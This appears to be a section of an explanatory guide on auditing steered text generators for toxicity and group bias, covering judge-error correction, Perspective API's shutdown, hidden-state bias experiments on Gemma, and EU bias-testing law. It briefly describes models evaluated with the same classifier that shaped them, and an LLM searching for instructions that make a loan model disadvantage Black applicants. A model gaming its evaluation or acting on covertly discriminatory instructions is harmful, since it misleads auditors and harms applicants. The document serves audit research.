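The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty, because t and f are estimates. If the auditor estimates f, group A's false positive rate, as 10% from 200 harmless texts, that alone makes the corrected rate uncertain by about 5 points in either direction, so a true rate of 5% could be estimated as anywhere from 0% to 10%. With 2,000 harmless texts, the margin is 1.6 points. When only 5% of texts are toxic, an error in f changes the result 19 times as much as an equal error in t, so most of the labeled texts should be harmless.

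CLEAM's confidence intervals treat the classifier's error rates as exact, which is reasonable only after a large validation study. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, uses a more cautious method. It resamples the papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the judge's error rates and recalculating the corrected result. An auditor of a text generator would resample whole prompts with all their continuations, which also accounts for the similarity between texts from the same prompt.

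The denominator t − f shrinks as the judge gets worse, and the result becomes unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also considers an estimator without this denominator:

estimate = human rate in the labeled sample + λ × (judge's rate in all texts − judge's rate in the labeled sample)

The auditor chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. The many unlabeled texts add precision if the judge is good, but if it is poor, the best λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. The labeled texts must be a random sample of the output being audited.

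A classifier's error rates on other texts may not hold for steered text. Teo and colleagues measured their classifiers' error rates on real photographs and found that these rates worked well for generated images. But steering changes the kind of toxic text that remains. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of openly abusive texts and 30% of those that only hint at abuse. If openly abusive texts make up 80% of the toxic texts before steering and 20% afterwards, the classifier's sensitivity falls from 78% to 42%. An auditor who still used 78% would underestimate how much toxicity is left, so each steering strength needs its own labeled sample.

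*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a language model that checked conversations with transaction agents, points out that no correction is possible if the judge flags nothing. There may have been nothing to find, or the judge may have missed everything. This is a risk with strongly steered text. Having people read a random sample solves the problem. If they find no toxic texts among 300, the true rate is probably below 1%, provided they judged the texts correctly.

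These formulas treat human labels as correct, even where raters disagree or misread a dialect. Reporting results separately for raters who belong to the group and those who don't would show how much the conclusion depends on who the raters are.

### Why the steering classifier can't be the judge

Suppose a filter removes every text that its classifier flags, and an auditor then uses the same classifier to measure the remaining texts. The auditor will find 0% toxicity for every group, whatever the texts contain. If 10% of the generator's texts are toxic and the classifier catches 90% of them while flagging 5% of harmless texts, about 1.2% of the remaining texts are toxic. If the abuse aimed at a group is mostly implicit, the classifier might catch only 40% of it, and 6.6% of the remaining texts would be toxic, a difference the audit would miss.

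Steering with probabilities has a milder form of the same effect. It favors texts with good scores even when the scores are wrong, so the classifier's mistakes collect in the output, where the same classifier can't detect them. It also can't detect harmless texts about a group if it has already removed them.

A second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two classifiers trained on the same comments will probably both overrate the toxicity of harmless sentences about gay people. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how common it is to use the same classifier in both training and evaluation. Researchers used Perspective's scores as training labels for steering methods such as DExperts, then graded the results with Perspective. Developers also filtered training data with Perspective and evaluated the finished models with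 it. A model that had inherited Perspective's errors would do well on such a test.

### The closure of Perspective

Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on December 31, 2026, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers users no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data.

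Perspective's scores were always difficult to compare over time because Jigsaw updated the model without version numbers. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) describes rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that researchers had scored with Perspective in 2020. In February 2023, the average toxicity score was 34% lower. About 10,000 of the roughly 22,000 toxic prompts no longer counted as toxic, according to Hartmann and colleagues, and the new scores changed the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known benchmark. An auditor who had scored unsteered text in 2020 and steered text in 2023 would have credited the steering with an improvement caused by the change in Perspective. Auditors should score all the texts in an audit with the same version of the judge.

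The scores are also hard to interpret as probabilities. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalized them on a collection of texts, half of which were toxic. If a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of toxicity there, the same score means only about a 17% chance in a collection where 5% are toxic, assuming the score distributions for toxic texts and for harmless texts are each the same in both collections. Perspective also processed only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation, so an insult near the end of a long story would not have affected the score.

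Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Auditors can use these scores to check how a new judge differs from Perspective for each group, but not to score new text. Auditors already using Perspective should score all the generator's output and save the results before the end of December.

Perspective's replacements also have weaknesses. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation service can change while keeping the same name, as Perspective did. Guard models such as Llama Guard let the user write the definition of harmful text, so results depend on that wording. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with published weights, which an auditor can keep and rerun years later.

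### Equal outputs from a biased model

An audit that finds no unequal outputs supports that conclusion only for the prompts and settings it tested. Google's Gemma-3-12B approved mortgages at equal rates for Black and white applicants but still distinguished between them internally. Tripathy and Buckmann found that the average difference between its hidden states for the two sets of names grew from layer to layer, then nearly vanished in the last one.

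To test whether this difference could affect decisions, they multiplied it by 40 and added it to the hidden states for 32 approved applicants with white names. Doing this in some of the middle layers turned almost all the approvals into denials. Shifting the hidden states for applicants with Black names in the opposite direction had little effect. As a placebo, they used the difference between two sets of names from the same racial group, which was much smaller and had much less effect.

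A push that large doesn't occur in normal use, so the experiment is better evidence of what the model could do than of what it normally does. The results also varied between models. Qwen2.5 was more sensitive in the opposite direction, and steering Llama-3.1 didn't produce reliable decisions.

Rewording the instructions is a more realistic test. Tripathy and Buckmann had a second language model search for instructions that would disadvantage Black applicants without mentioning race. With the most effective version, Gemma approved 37.6% of 500 applicants with white names and 10.0% of their counterparts with Black names. But that version included an instruction to consider names, which is close to requesting the bias. The least effective of the four versions, which did not mention names, produced approval rates of 19.6% and 17.8%.

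The experiments tested decisions rather than stories or conversations, and they used no attribute classifier. They are still relevant to steered generators because methods such as PPLM change hidden states directly and could reactivate a difference that the model normally suppresses. An audit at w = 0 therefore can't show whether the steered system's outputs are unequal, and a developer who changes the instructions, fine-tuning or steering method needs to repeat the audit.

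### Sensitive data under EU law

Some audits require information about who the users are, for example to check whether a chatbot gives worse answers to people from an ethnic minority. EU law restricts the use of special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Dialect isn't on the list either, though using it to infer a user's race could well count as using special category data.

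Until this year, the AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk AI systems to process such data for bias testing, and many text generators aren't in that class. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that rule with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The amendments have been in force since July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

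The permission is an exception. The processing must be strictly necessary to find or correct biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. All of these conditions also apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes.
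- Only authorized people have access, under confidentiality obligations and with a record of who used the data.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The company records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The condition on synthetic data matters most for this audit. Prompts about invented people contain no one's personal data, so most of the audit doesn't need Article 4a. A company may find it hard to justify using real users' data for a question it could answer with paired prompts. It has a stronger case for questions it can't answer that way, such as whether a reward model's scores are calibrated for what Black users actually write.

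The ban on access by other parties, read literally, also prevents a company from giving such data to an outside auditor. The company would have to do the comparison itself and share only the results. Outside auditors can recruit volunteers and ask for their explicit consent, which is a separate legal basis under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

Article 4a permits bias testing but doesn't require it, and the text is explicit about this for systems that aren't high-risk. The rules may change again. The German news site netzpolitik.org reports on its page *Digitaler Omnibus* that EU governments agreed in October 2026 on their position on a separate reform of data protection law, but that reform is not yet law.
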